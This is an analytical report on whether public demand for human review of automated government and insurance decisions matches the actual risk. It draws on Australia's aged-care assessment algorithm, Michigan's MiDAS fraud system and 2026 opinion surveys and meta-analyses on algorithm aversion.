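# When the public demands human control over automated decisions, and whether the demand matches the risk

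## The demand for a human decider and the risk it should answer to

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that an official or employee would otherwise make, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, gets a loan, is released before trial or has a medical bill paid. The software may apply a fixed points table or a statistical model built from past cases. In surveys, large majorities say they would rather have a person make consequential decisions about them, and some courts and legislatures have begun to act on similar concerns. In South Africa, for example, the High Court ruled that the automated vetting of applicants for a social relief grant was unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Public demand for a human decider doesn't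 establish that a human would make fewer or less harmful mistakes, so an official responding to that demand needs to know both how strong it is and what a human would add.

### A case from Australian aged care

Since November 2025, the Australian government has relied on a digital questionnaire and scoring system, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), to decide how much paid help an older person receives at home and how soon it starts. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then produces a funding level, and another produces a priority category.

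SBS News, in *Never seen anything so complicated*, described how this affected John Wilson, a 91-year-old who had fallen ill with sepsis. The IAT placed him at the second-highest funding level, worth $58,000 a year, more than his family had expected. It also ranked him as a low priority, and the family learned he would have to wait ten months. His daughter, Lynne Meehan, wrote several times to the aged care minister in January 2026. Wilson died in late April, three weeks before his funding came through.

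Humans were already involved in this process. An assessor gathered the information, and a public servant, the assessment delegate, formally made the decision. According to emails in the Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), delegates decide the funding classification but must follow the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe. The health minister, Mark Butler, could therefore point to "substantial human involvement" while critics complained that no human could change the result. Liao notes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance promised assessors an override, which disappeared before the tool went live.

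"I want a human" could have meant several things in Wilson's case. An assessor who knew his circumstances could have decided his priority without any score. Or an assessor could have checked the priority the algorithm proposed, with the power to replace it before the family heard anything. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended giving delegates this kind of power (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). A month later, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

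A human could also hear the appeal. That route existed, but SBS News reported that a response typically took 90 days, so the response to a request made in January would have come around the time Wilson died. Or a human could answer for the outcome, by explaining it and taking the blame if it was wrong. Meehan wrote letters to a minister who did answer for the system, and the money still came too late.

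These wishes call for different remedies at very different prices. If what people mainly want is an appeal that works, then a department that hires enough staff to decide every case by hand has overspent, and one that adds a signature to every letter has given them nothing. (Wilson's family, for that matter, had no quarrel with the funding level, only with the queue.)

### Who makes the final call

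Decision authority is the power to make the final decision in a case. It comes in four levels: the algorithm alone, a human after algorithmic screening, a human advised by an algorithm, and a human alone.

The IAT belongs at the first level, whatever the delegate's formal role, because the delegate cannot depart from the algorithm's result. An older example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced in 2013. For about two years, the agency let it make fraud findings against benefit claimants, in many cases with no staff involvement.

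With algorithmic screening, software sorts the cases and people decide the ones it flags. These reviewers never see the rest, so they can correct only one kind of mistake. If the software flags suspicious claims, a reviewer can clear an honest claimant but cannot catch a fraud that the software missed. Screening can also become automation in practice without any change in the rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes a lawsuit over an algorithm at the American health insurer Cigna. The suit cites press reports that the company denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, with its doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If the allegation is right, the algorithm was in effect deciding the claims, although doctors formally had the final say.

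A human advised by an algorithm decides every case with the software's output in view. Lynda Henderson, one of the IAT's designers, seems to have wanted this arrangement. Aged Care Insite quotes her on her "fury" that the tool had become a prescriptive algorithm, and recommends using it as a guide from which assessors can depart. At the last level, a human decides alone, with no algorithmic output to consult.

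Human review, in which a person checks an algorithm's output and can change it, does not fit neatly into any one of these levels. If a person reviews every case, a human always makes the final decision, but if review happens only on request, the algorithm decides for everyone who does not ask. The Australian government's recent concessions are narrower than either. Liao reports that under a new escalation pathway for complex cases, assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. A review route for exceptional circumstances should follow in January 2027.

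### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers often call the preference for a human "algorithm aversion", but they use the term for different situations. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish three in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*. In the strict use, people prefer a human even though the algorithm generally performs better. In a softer use, they prefer the human when nobody knows which performs better. Some authors apply the term even when the human performs better, and Sunstein and Gaffe observe that the preference then does not look like a mistake.

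The strict sense of algorithm aversion, extended to cases where the human and the algorithm perform equally well, is the most useful for policy because it marks the point at which accuracy can no longer justify preferring the human. Applying it requires evidence about how well each performs. There are no public data on the IAT's accuracy, so nobody can say whether Australians who want an override for it are algorithm-averse in this sense.

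Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, is the tendency to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's or to rely on it more. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the phrase in *Algorithm appreciation*, where they point out that people already use algorithms in place of travel agents, matchmakers and movie critics. Appreciation can be as misplaced as aversion if the algorithm is poor.

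### What a reviewer adds

Judging whether a demand for human control matches the risk requires comparing the harm that occurs with a human involved to the harm that occurs without one. The total harm from a system's mistakes is the wrong measure, because some of that harm would occur with a human present too.

Suppose that an agency decides N cases a year and that each error does harm h, expressed in money or any other common unit. Let pA be the error rate when the algorithm decides alone and pAH the error rate when a human reviewer is added. The reviewer's contribution is the expected harm without the reviewer minus the expected harm with one:

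reviewer's contribution = N × h × (pA − pAH)

The result is positive if the reviewer prevents harm and negative if the reviewer causes it, for instance by overturning more correct decisions than wrong ones.

An algorithm that errs in 4% of 100,000 cases makes 4,000 errors. Adding a human reviewer causes 1,000 more errors if the error rate rises to 5%, and prevents 1,000 if it falls to 3%.

| Error rate with reviewer | Change in errors | Contribution at 500 per error | Contribution at 50,000 per error |
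|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 more | −0.5 million | −50 million |
| 3% | 1,000 fewer | +0.5 million | +50 million |

Raising the stakes a hundredfold makes the reviewer's effect a hundred times larger, but the reviewer still helps only if pAH is below pA. The argument that "this decision is too important to leave to a machine" is therefore incomplete. A decision's importance doesn't show that a reviewer would help, though it is a good reason to find out.

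The error rate of the human and algorithm together, pAH, cannot be inferred from the human's own record. A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm may still catch some of its blunders, while a more accurate one may approve whatever appears on the screen. The formula also treats all errors as equally costly, which they seldom are. Suppose 3,000 of the algorithm's 4,000 errors cost 500 each and the other 1,000 cost 50,000 each, for a total of 51.5 million. A reviewer who halves the expensive errors to 500 but lets the cheap ones grow to 4,500 cuts the total harm by 24.25 million, to 27.25 million, even though the error rate rises from 4% to 5%. When errors differ in cost, the calculation has to be done separately for each kind.

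In practice, finding the two error rates is the hard part. By early June 2026, the Australian health department had finalized 606 of the 989 requests for review of IAT decisions. According to Liao, it changed or set aside the result in 132 of them and affirmed it in 92, while most of the others were withdrawn or had no legal standing. Butler called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small." The 132 are less than 0.1% of the more than 200,000 assessments completed in the previous financial year, but they are 22% of the finalized requests and 59% of those that ended in a change or an affirmation. None of these percentages is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review differ from people who do not, and some people with a wrong result never ask.

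The Ombudsman did not establish the rate either. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health at La Trobe University, told SBS News that a conservative estimate would be within 1%, which would mean up to 2,000 wrong results a year from 200,000 assessments. He added that an error of one level near the top of the scale deprives a person of four hours of care a week. These figures give rough guesses for N, h and pA, but there is no such guess for pAH because assessors have not yet had an override to use.

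Michigan's figures don't show whether staff involvement made fraud findings more accurate. When the state re-examined a set of MiDAS fraud findings, 93% turned out to be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had re-examined 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). But these were different cases, and nobody had assigned them to staff at random, so staff may have handled those with stronger evidence of fraud. Both percentages also cover only people whom the agency found guilty of fraud, so they don't measure how much fraud went unnoticed.

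### What an average leaves out

Even a well-measured error rate is only part of the risk because, among other things, it doesn't show who bears the errors. On June 3, 2026 the Australian government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the IAT's results had repeatedly failed to reflect the urgency of cases that were deteriorating quickly. Such failures barely change the overall error rate. If 200 people in 100,000 have a rare condition and an algorithm misjudges all of them, the rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. A reviewer who recognizes the condition would help those 200 people a great deal but would hardly change the rate. Overrides can also affect people whose cases nobody is reviewing. The department describes aged-care funding as limited, so moving one person forward in the queue may leave someone else waiting longer.

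Errors may also repeat. In 72% of the Michigan reversals, affecting nearly 5,000 people, the problem involved quarterly wage information that the agency had averaged. Individual officials make mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same one thousands of times. However, a repeated error has a single cause, and an agency that finds it can correct every affected case at once. A reviewer who looks at files one by one may struggle to notice the pattern, and the staff involved in these Michigan cases evidently did not stop it.

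It also matters whether an error can be undone. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who lost their benefits as a result, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Under a $20 million settlement, they are to get back more than the agency had claimed from them, but they waited almost nine years for it. A refund that late repairs only part of the damage for someone who could not pay the rent in 2014, and in Wilson's case no later correction was possible.

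Finally, an algorithm may fail rarely but disastrously. Suppose that in any given year it has a 1% chance of a fault that spoils half of its 100,000 decisions. That adds an expected 500 errors a year, which is small next to the 4,000 in the example above. But the fault would produce 50,000 errors at once, and in most years the record would show no sign of the danger. A pilot study would probably miss it too. Part of a reviewer's value may lie in noticing such a failure early, which an ordinary year's error rates don't measure.

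### When demand tracks risk

The demand for a human tracks risk if, across decisions, it is stronger where the reviewer's contribution is larger, and weak or absent where the contribution is zero or negative. Demand can track risk even if people don't know any error rates, although they may find it hard to track risk without them.

Two imaginary decisions of 100,000 cases each show the difference between tracking risk and responding to stakes. In the first, which concerns disability pensions, an error costs 50,000 and a human reviewer raises the error rate from 4% to 5%. In the second, which concerns parking permits, an error costs 500 and a reviewer lowers the rate from 4% to 3%. Most people would presumably insist on a human for the pensions and care little about having one for the permits. If their demand tracked risk, they would want a reviewer only for the permits, because the reviewer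 does 50 million in damage on pensions and prevents 0.5 million on permits. If the reviewer lowered the error rate equally in both decisions, a demand that tracked risk would also be far stronger for pensions. A survey showing that people want humans for important decisions thus fits both a demand that tracks risk and one that responds to stakes, unless it comes with evidence on what the humans contribute.

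Telling people how well each decider performs is one way to separate a liking for humans as such from a liking for fewer errors. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson had 9,000 respondents choose between pairs of deciders for pretrial release and for bank loans. Each profile stated whether the decider was a human or an algorithm and gave three measures of its performance. This was a conjoint experiment, in which these features vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. However, the design compares humans with algorithms and leaves out a third option, a human who reviews an algorithm's output.

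People may also want a human decider for reasons that have little to do with risk. Sunstein and Gaffe identify several sources of aversion to algorithms. One is the belief that certain experts have unique knowledge, a belief about performance that evidence could confirm or refute. Two others, a desire for agency and a moral objection to judgment by algorithm, could survive proof that the human reviewer prevents no errors. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) likewise calls for transparency and accessible review alongside human oversight. The Ombudsman recommended an override without having tested whether the IAT's clinical results were correct. Its concern was that assessors who judged an outcome clinically inappropriate had no authority to replace it, and that concern would remain even if such outcomes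 were rare.

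## Finding out how strong the demand is

Most Americans consistently tell pollsters that they don't want software to have the final say in important decisions about them. The share who want no AI involved at all varies much more, from 12% to 54% in 2026 surveys, depending on the task and the other answers offered. Before using such a figure, an official needs to know what the pollster asked and whether people act on the preference when they face a real choice.

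### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% want no AI involved, depending on the decision. Another 34% would accept AI as an assistant in hiring, and 26% would accept it in parole decisions. Americans therefore disagree mainly about whether a human should decide alone or with an algorithm's advice. For a department that never planned to remove its staff, this disagreement is more informative than the broad opposition to unsupervised AI.

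Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked instead about a right to a human, a legal entitlement to have a person rather than a machine handle or reconsider one's case. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports support of 73% for government, 74% for education and essential services, 76% for legal proceedings and 79% for medical and mental health care. Support was also 79% for cases in which an AI "decides against you". Daily users of AI wanted regulation too, which surprised the researchers. Support varied little between fields, so many respondents may have been endorsing a principle without weighing each service separately.

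Answers to questions about healthcare vary more. In the Pew Research Center report *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked about eight tasks and let respondents choose AI on its own, AI with a final human review, or no AI. When the task was translating for a patient, 26% accepted AI on its own, 52% wanted a human review and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% accepted AI on its own and 46% wanted no AI.

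Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people would rely on an AI tool, a human or both to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% said they would rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What the question offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | AI, a human or both |
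| The Independent, on the Johns Hopkins poll | Published in June | 2,122 adults | A legal right to deal with a person |
| Yam and colleagues | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults, randomly recruited panel | AI alone, AI with human review, or no AI |
| Rutgers University | July 5–August 1 | 5,154 adults, online, not a random sample | AI decides, AI assists, or no AI |

The Rutgers team set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, then reweighted the answers to match the population. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others, and weighting can't fully correct for that. If so, the true demand for humans would be higher than the survey found. The Pew panel recruits from random addresses, but its cumulative response rate is 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Its margin of error of 1.8 percentage points covers only random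 sampling error.

Still, sampling is unlikely to explain why 14% want a human alone in one survey and about half do in another, because the questions differ in so many ways. Quinnipiac asked about scans and told respondents to assume the AI was better, while Rutgers asked about decisions such as parole without any such assumption. "Both" also sounds like it combines the strengths of human and AI, while "AI assists" may suggest that the human has handed over part of the job.

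### The same 60%, three years apart

In late October 2026, news outlets reported that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) gave the same percentage, so the outlets may have been repeating an old figure.

*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) describes the new survey of June 2026, in which 60% were uncomfortable, 30% comfortable and 10% not sure (Pasquini, 2026, *Appendix*). In the earlier survey of 11,004 adults, 39% were comfortable, as IT-Online reported at the time. Confusing the two surveys is understandable, because Healthcare Dive cited the 2023 figure in its August 2026 coverage of AI in healthcare.

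Discomfort may have grown between the two surveys, even though the share of people who said they were uncomfortable stayed at 60%. The share who said they were comfortable fell by nine points, but the two shares in the older survey add up to 99%, which leaves no room for a "not sure" group. The new answer option probably drew people from both sides. The older question was also about a provider who "relied on" AI, while the newer one is about a doctor who "used" it, which sounds milder. Both changes would tend to lower the share who say they are uncomfortable, though nobody can tell by how much without asking the old question again.

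### How the method changes the answer

The simplest survey questions ask whether people agree with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, and they have little reason to disagree when the statement describes a protection without mentioning its drawbacks. Rutgers University reports that 76% or 77% want employers, companies and schools to disclose their use of AI in evaluating people, while fewer than 6% disagree. The question on regulation asked respondents to weigh the risks of AI against the promotion of innovation, and 59% favored strict rules while 25% favored minimal ones. Disclosure may be more popular than regulation, so the difference between these results doesn't measure the effect of the question format. But when almost no one disagrees, officials should wonder whether the question included any reason to object.

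A forced-choice question makes respondents pick from a list, so the result depends on which alternatives the pollster includes. In a poll of 1,000 adults, Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 62.9% would "only trust a human provider" to adjust their medicines. Someone who gives that answer might still be content with software that proposes a dose and a pharmacist who approves it, but the pollster has to offer that option explicitly to find out.

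Conjoint experiments go further. In one, Bansak and Paulson had respondents choose between pairs of deciders whose features varied at random. The usual result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the chance that respondents pick an option when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The AMCE for a human decider is the share of human options that respondents picked minus the share of algorithmic options that they picked. Because accuracy and the other features vary at random, the human options are on average no more accurate than the algorithmic ones, so the difference reflects only whether the decider is a human or an algorithm.

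Researchers can also use AMCEs to estimate how many extra errors people would accept to have a human decide. Suppose that making the decider human raises the chance that respondents choose an option by 6 percentage points, and that cutting the error rate by one point raises it by 3. Respondents would then, on average, accept about two extra errors per hundred decisions in exchange for a human decider. Unlike "79% support", that number can be compared with the reviewer's effect on the error rate.

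An AMCE doesn't show how many people hold a preference. Suppose every pair contains a human and an algorithm, 30% of respondents always pick the human, and the other 70% look only at accuracy. The human is more accurate in half the pairs, so the 70% pick the human half the time. Respondents as a whole then choose the human 65% of the time and the algorithm 35%, which gives an AMCE of 30 points even though most of them don't care who decides. A large group with a weak preference can produce the same figure but would call for a different policy. Opt-in human review would suit the small group with a strong preference well and cost far less than a reviewer for everyone.

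Advice-taking tasks replace opinions with behavior. A participant estimates some quantity, sees advice, and may revise the estimate. The researcher then calculates how far the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 25%. Logg and colleagues used this measure and found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a human. But the participants always made the final decision themselves and could ignore the algorithm whenever it looked wrong, so we can't tell from this result whether they would let it decide for them.

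Finally, researchers can pay people according to the accuracy of whichever forecast they choose to rely on. Payment discourages careless answers and shows what people choose when a mistake costs them money. But it also makes accuracy their main concern. A benefit claimant wants an accurate decision too, but may also want a hearing or an explanation, which participants paid only for accuracy have no reason to insist on.

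### Which human, and at what price?

Most survey questions describe the AI at least briefly but don't describe the human. Respondents may well imagine an attentive expert with time to read the file, when the actual alternative could be a contractor working through a queue.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 results from 129 datasets and found that people followed advice more closely when the adviser was described favorably. They moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one. If descriptions affect preferences about who should decide in the same way, answers to a question about "a human" depend on how competent a human the respondent imagines. The effect may be small when people already imagine someone competent. In a survey of six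 countries about decisions that mostly carried serious risks, a short account of the human's expertise added only 3 percentage points to an already strong majority for humans.

Poll questions are usually just as vague about what the person can do. A legal right to interact with a person, as in the Johns Hopkins poll, would not have helped John Wilson, the Australian who died waiting for his aged-care funding, because his assessor could not change the result. "AI with human review" has the same weakness. It could describe a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a claim, as the lawsuit against Cigna alleges, but such a brief review would probably not satisfy many of the people who chose that answer.

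Quinnipiac's question about scans is more specific than most, but it omits a crucial figure, how accurate the AI and a human would be together. Respondents learned only that the AI was more accurate than a human. One of the university's computing professors read the result as a lack of trust in AI. That reading fits the 14% who chose the human alone, since they gave up accuracy to avoid the AI. The 81% who chose both may simply have assumed that two readers catch more than one. Whether they do depends on pAH, the error rate with a reviewer, which respondents had to guess.

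None of the questions in the table mentions expense or delay either. Having a person decide usually takes extra money or time, and the burden may fall on whoever is waiting for the decision. An official who wants a usable answer could ask, "Would you rather have a decision from software in two days, or from a trained caseworker in six weeks who can depart from the software's result?" The official could vary the six-week wait at random across respondents to learn how long it must be before a majority no longer chooses the caseworker.

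### What the experiments show when pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so its estimate depends less on any single question. Two large meta-analyses of preferences between AI and humans use Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual responses spread). A negative d means people favored the human on average. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly drawn response to the human is more favorable than a randomly drawn response to the AI about 54% of the time when d is −0.15 and about 64% of the time when d is −0.50.

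Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people's preferences depend on whether they think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task calls for treating them as individuals. When AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI, with an effect size (d) of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives an example of each preference. People readily turn to AI for stock forecasts, but for skin cancer, patients often prefer a doctor even to a more accurate system because they feel that their own circumstances matter.

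The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations. After the removal of eight outliers, they look like this:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The −0.43 result comes closest to strict algorithm aversion, because people prefer the human even though they regard the AI as more capable. But this capability is only perceived, and someone can believe that an AI is better on average but worse for an unusual case like their own. Their preference would then rest on a belief about accuracy, which might be correct, as it was for the Australians with motor neurone disease whom the aged-care algorithm misjudged.

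Many government decisions about individuals probably belong in the right-hand column, so Qin and colleagues' framework predicts a preference for humans in those decisions regardless of the software's record. Its predictions are less reliable for any particular program. Even in the group that favors AI, the range that should contain 80% of new results runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could find a mild preference for humans. The evidence is also dated, because the analysis includes no articles from after 2022, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

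Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. The overall d was −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08), a small preference for humans. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and at least a quarter of them favored AI by 0.26 or more. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one decision, and the more useful results concern what moves it. Li and colleagues estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

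| Feature of the study | Change in d | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.475 | Yes |
| The AI acts, instead of advising | −0.335 | Yes |
| The task uses sensitive personal data | −0.228 | Yes |
| The task involves a moral judgment | −0.204 | Yes |
| The outcome affects people other than the user | −0.061 | No |
| The user takes an active part in the process | +0.048 | No |
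| Each later year of publication | +0.020 | Yes |

People resist an AI that carries out decisions with little or no human intervention more than one whose advice they can ignore. This difference matters most for choosing who has authority over a decision, and it agrees with the Rutgers and Pew answers. The capability effect is even larger, but it rests on only 21 of the 287 results.

Two of the rows are easy to misread. The −0.061 is for effects on other people, and it doesn't show how much the stakes matter, because a decision can ruin the user's life without affecting anyone else. "An active part" means that the user participates, for example by supplying information or adjusting the system, so that row doesn't show whether people become more willing to accept an AI when an official checks its output.

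Recent polls show growing pessimism about AI, despite the upward trend over the years in the experiments. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The results may differ because the experiments measure how people respond to AI relative to a human doing the same task. A person can worry more about AI's effect on jobs or politics while thinking it compares better with a human adviser than it used to. The experiments are also older than the polls, so the trend may have reversed since.

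A third meta-analysis separates bystanders, who only judge advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders rated AI and human content about equally, while decision-makers generally preferred advice from humans. That preference weakened when the matter had little personal relevance. Most respondents to a poll about parole are bystanders, so the poll could understate how much a prisoner with a hearing next month wants a human on the board. This inference is uncertain because the prisoner fits neither category and usually can't reject the board's decision the way a decision-maker can reject advice.

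### Words and conduct

Some people who object to AI in surveys also use it. In the June 2026 survey that found 60% uncomfortable with a doctor's use of AI, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Even among people more concerned than excited about AI, 21% used chatbots for health.

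These totals don't show that people are hypocritical. Since 60% and 34% add up to less than 100%, the people who are uncomfortable and the people who use chatbots could be entirely different people. The two groups must overlap in the Rutgers survey, where 72% had used a major AI tool and more than 90% would not let AI make the final call on, say, a loan. At least 62% of adults therefore belong to both groups. They aren't contradicting themselves, because a person who asks a chatbot about a rash can still ignore the answer, ask again or go to a doctor, while a loan applicant rejected by an algorithm has lost control of the decision.

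Figures for use are also less reliable than they look, because they too come from surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 50% use chatbots to find the cause of symptoms, twice the share just given, because it evidently put that question only to chatbot users. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 20% said they had used AI for medical advice. In a February poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, about three in ten said they had used AI tools for health information in the past year, according to PBS. The figures may differ partly because "advice" sounds more serious than "information", and because a list of eight reasons helps people remember more than a single question does.

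People who use AI don't always prefer it to a human, either. PBS notes signs that some Americans ask AI about their health because they are struggling to get professional care. In the Pew survey, 22% of adults said they used chatbots because they were cheap or free, and 28% because they wanted information quickly. Someone who can't get an appointment for a month and asks a chatbot tonight has shown that they prefer a quick answer to none. They might have chosen a doctor if one had been available as quickly and at the same price.

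Patients whose care involves AI reveal even less about the demand, because many don't know AI is being used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 16% of respondents believed a provider had used AI in their care and 46% weren't sure. When asked about their say over its use, 63% wanted more and 21% were comfortable with what they had. A lack of complaints to a hospital therefore doesn't show consent, because patients who don't know AI was used never had a choice about it.

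People have not so far become more open to AI as they have grown more familiar with it. SSRS polled 1,007 adults in January 2026 for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center and found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Meanwhile, in the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool grew from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. These figures give an agency little reason to expect objections to fade as its clients get used to chatbots.

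The best test of a stated preference is a real choice with something at stake. In a field experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% picked the AI. By contrast, 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring, and 80% told Quinnipiac they would be unwilling to take a job with an AI as their direct supervisor.

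The comparison shows that not everyone who badly wants a job is averse to AI in hiring. It doesn't show that the Americans would change their minds, since the two groups live in different labor markets and answered different questions. More importantly, human recruiters made the hiring decision in every arm of the experiment. The applicants chose only who would ask the questions, and they may have cared about convenience or a less awkward conversation. In Australia's aged-care system, a human conducts the interview and an algorithm determines the result, so the 78% isn't evidence that older people there would accept the algorithm's decision.

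Experiments in general also don't show that resistance disappears once people have to act. In Li and colleagues' analysis, studies that measured behavior found less acceptance of AI than studies that measured attitudes, by 0.266, once the other features were held constant. Without that adjustment, the two kinds of study didn't differ reliably. Extra rewards for good performance raised acceptance by 0.360. But only 7 of the 287 results came from real-world settings, and much of what the studies counted as behavior took place in hypothetical scenarios.

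## Checking whether the stakes explain it

People want a human for some decisions more than for others, and the simplest explanation is that those decisions have higher stakes. The Pew answers fit this, since far more Americans ruled out AI for insurance claims than for translation. But "stakes" can mean at least four things, and a department would respond differently to each.

The size of the loss is how much worse off a wrong decision leaves someone, in money, health or liberty. A decision has moral weight if it involves judging what people deserve or whose interests come first. Its outcome is uncertain if nobody, human or machine, can predict it well. People may also feel a need to be treated as individuals because they believe a general rule would miss something about their case. A parole hearing involves all four factors: the prisoner may lose years of freedom, the board weighs remorse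 against the victims' claims, nobody knows who will reoffend, and the prisoner may feel unlike the other prisoners. A large but straightforward tax bill may involve only a loss. Because these factors often occur together, a survey that compares parole with music recommendations can't show which of them people are responding to.

### From a gift card to a traffic fine

For *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch collected 3,971 usable answers from Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent imagined one of four situations: a coffee shop choosing its best customer, who would win a $15 gift card; a bank considering the respondent for a $20,000 car loan; a drug company selecting patients to try a promising drug for a rare, possibly life-threatening disorder that the respondent had; or a traffic court reviewing a $250 fine for failing to stop completely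 at a stop sign.

The survey software randomly assigned each respondent a human or an algorithm, described both, and then offered the chance to switch. It described each as fairly accurate, fairly inaccurate or of unknown accuracy, chosen at random. The algorithm's terms and speed also varied at random. Its terms were either the same as the human's or better, such as a $200 fine instead of $300, and it took either as long as the human or two hours instead of five days.

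Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. The share was 58.4% for the loan, 56.4% for the gift card, 50.3% for the clinical trial and 44.0% for the traffic fine. Bambauer and Risch conclude that people wanted a human more as the stakes rose, with the loan as a puzzling exception.

If stakes means the size of the loss, the traffic case is an exception, like the loan. A patient who misses the trial could lose far more than a driver who pays $250, yet the driver's case produced the stronger demand for a human. In a pilot study, Bambauer and Risch also asked about a criminal prosecution, and preferences there didn't differ significantly from those for the traffic fine. The traffic case stands out because the court has to judge whether the driver did anything wrong, and the driver has an excuse, having stopped about as well as most people do. Bambauer and Risch suggest that respondents may have seen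 the loan as less subjective.

Changing the situation also had less effect than most of the other changes:

| What varied | Lower share choosing the algorithm | Higher share choosing the algorithm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy | 37.0% (inaccurate) | 65.8% (accurate) | 28.8 |
| Human's accuracy | 41.1% (accurate) | 66.8% (inaccurate) | 25.7 |
| Initial assignment | 41.7% (human) | 62.4% (algorithm) | 20.7 |
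| Terms | 42.7% (same) | 61.6% (algorithm better) | 18.9 |
| Situation | 44.0% (traffic fine) | 58.4% (loan) | 14.4 |
| Speed | 47.8% (same) | 56.7% (algorithm faster) | 8.9 |

Access to private information, such as whether the respondent paid bills on time, made no reliable difference. Bambauer and Risch call price the strongest influence, but a change from poor to good accuracy changed more people's choices. These comparisons are rough because the size of each effect depends on how large a contrast the researchers offered. For example, a $5 discount on the fine would presumably have mattered less than a $100 discount.

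The software made the initial assignment at random, so the assignment carried no information, yet it affected people's choices more than the situation did. A department could therefore raise or lower the apparent demand for a human by changing the default decider.

When the human and the algorithm offered equal terms and speed, most people chose the human: 65% if both error rates were unknown, and 60% if both were fairly accurate. This is mild algorithm aversion, if the term includes preferring the human when both perform equally well. Averaged over all the accuracy descriptions, the algorithm's share was 38% when terms and speed were equal, 47% when it was only faster, 57% when it only offered better terms, and 66% when it did both. Some respondents traded accuracy for money. When respondents were told that the algorithm was inaccurate and the human accurate, 17% chose the algorithm on equal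 terms and 34% chose it when it offered better ones.

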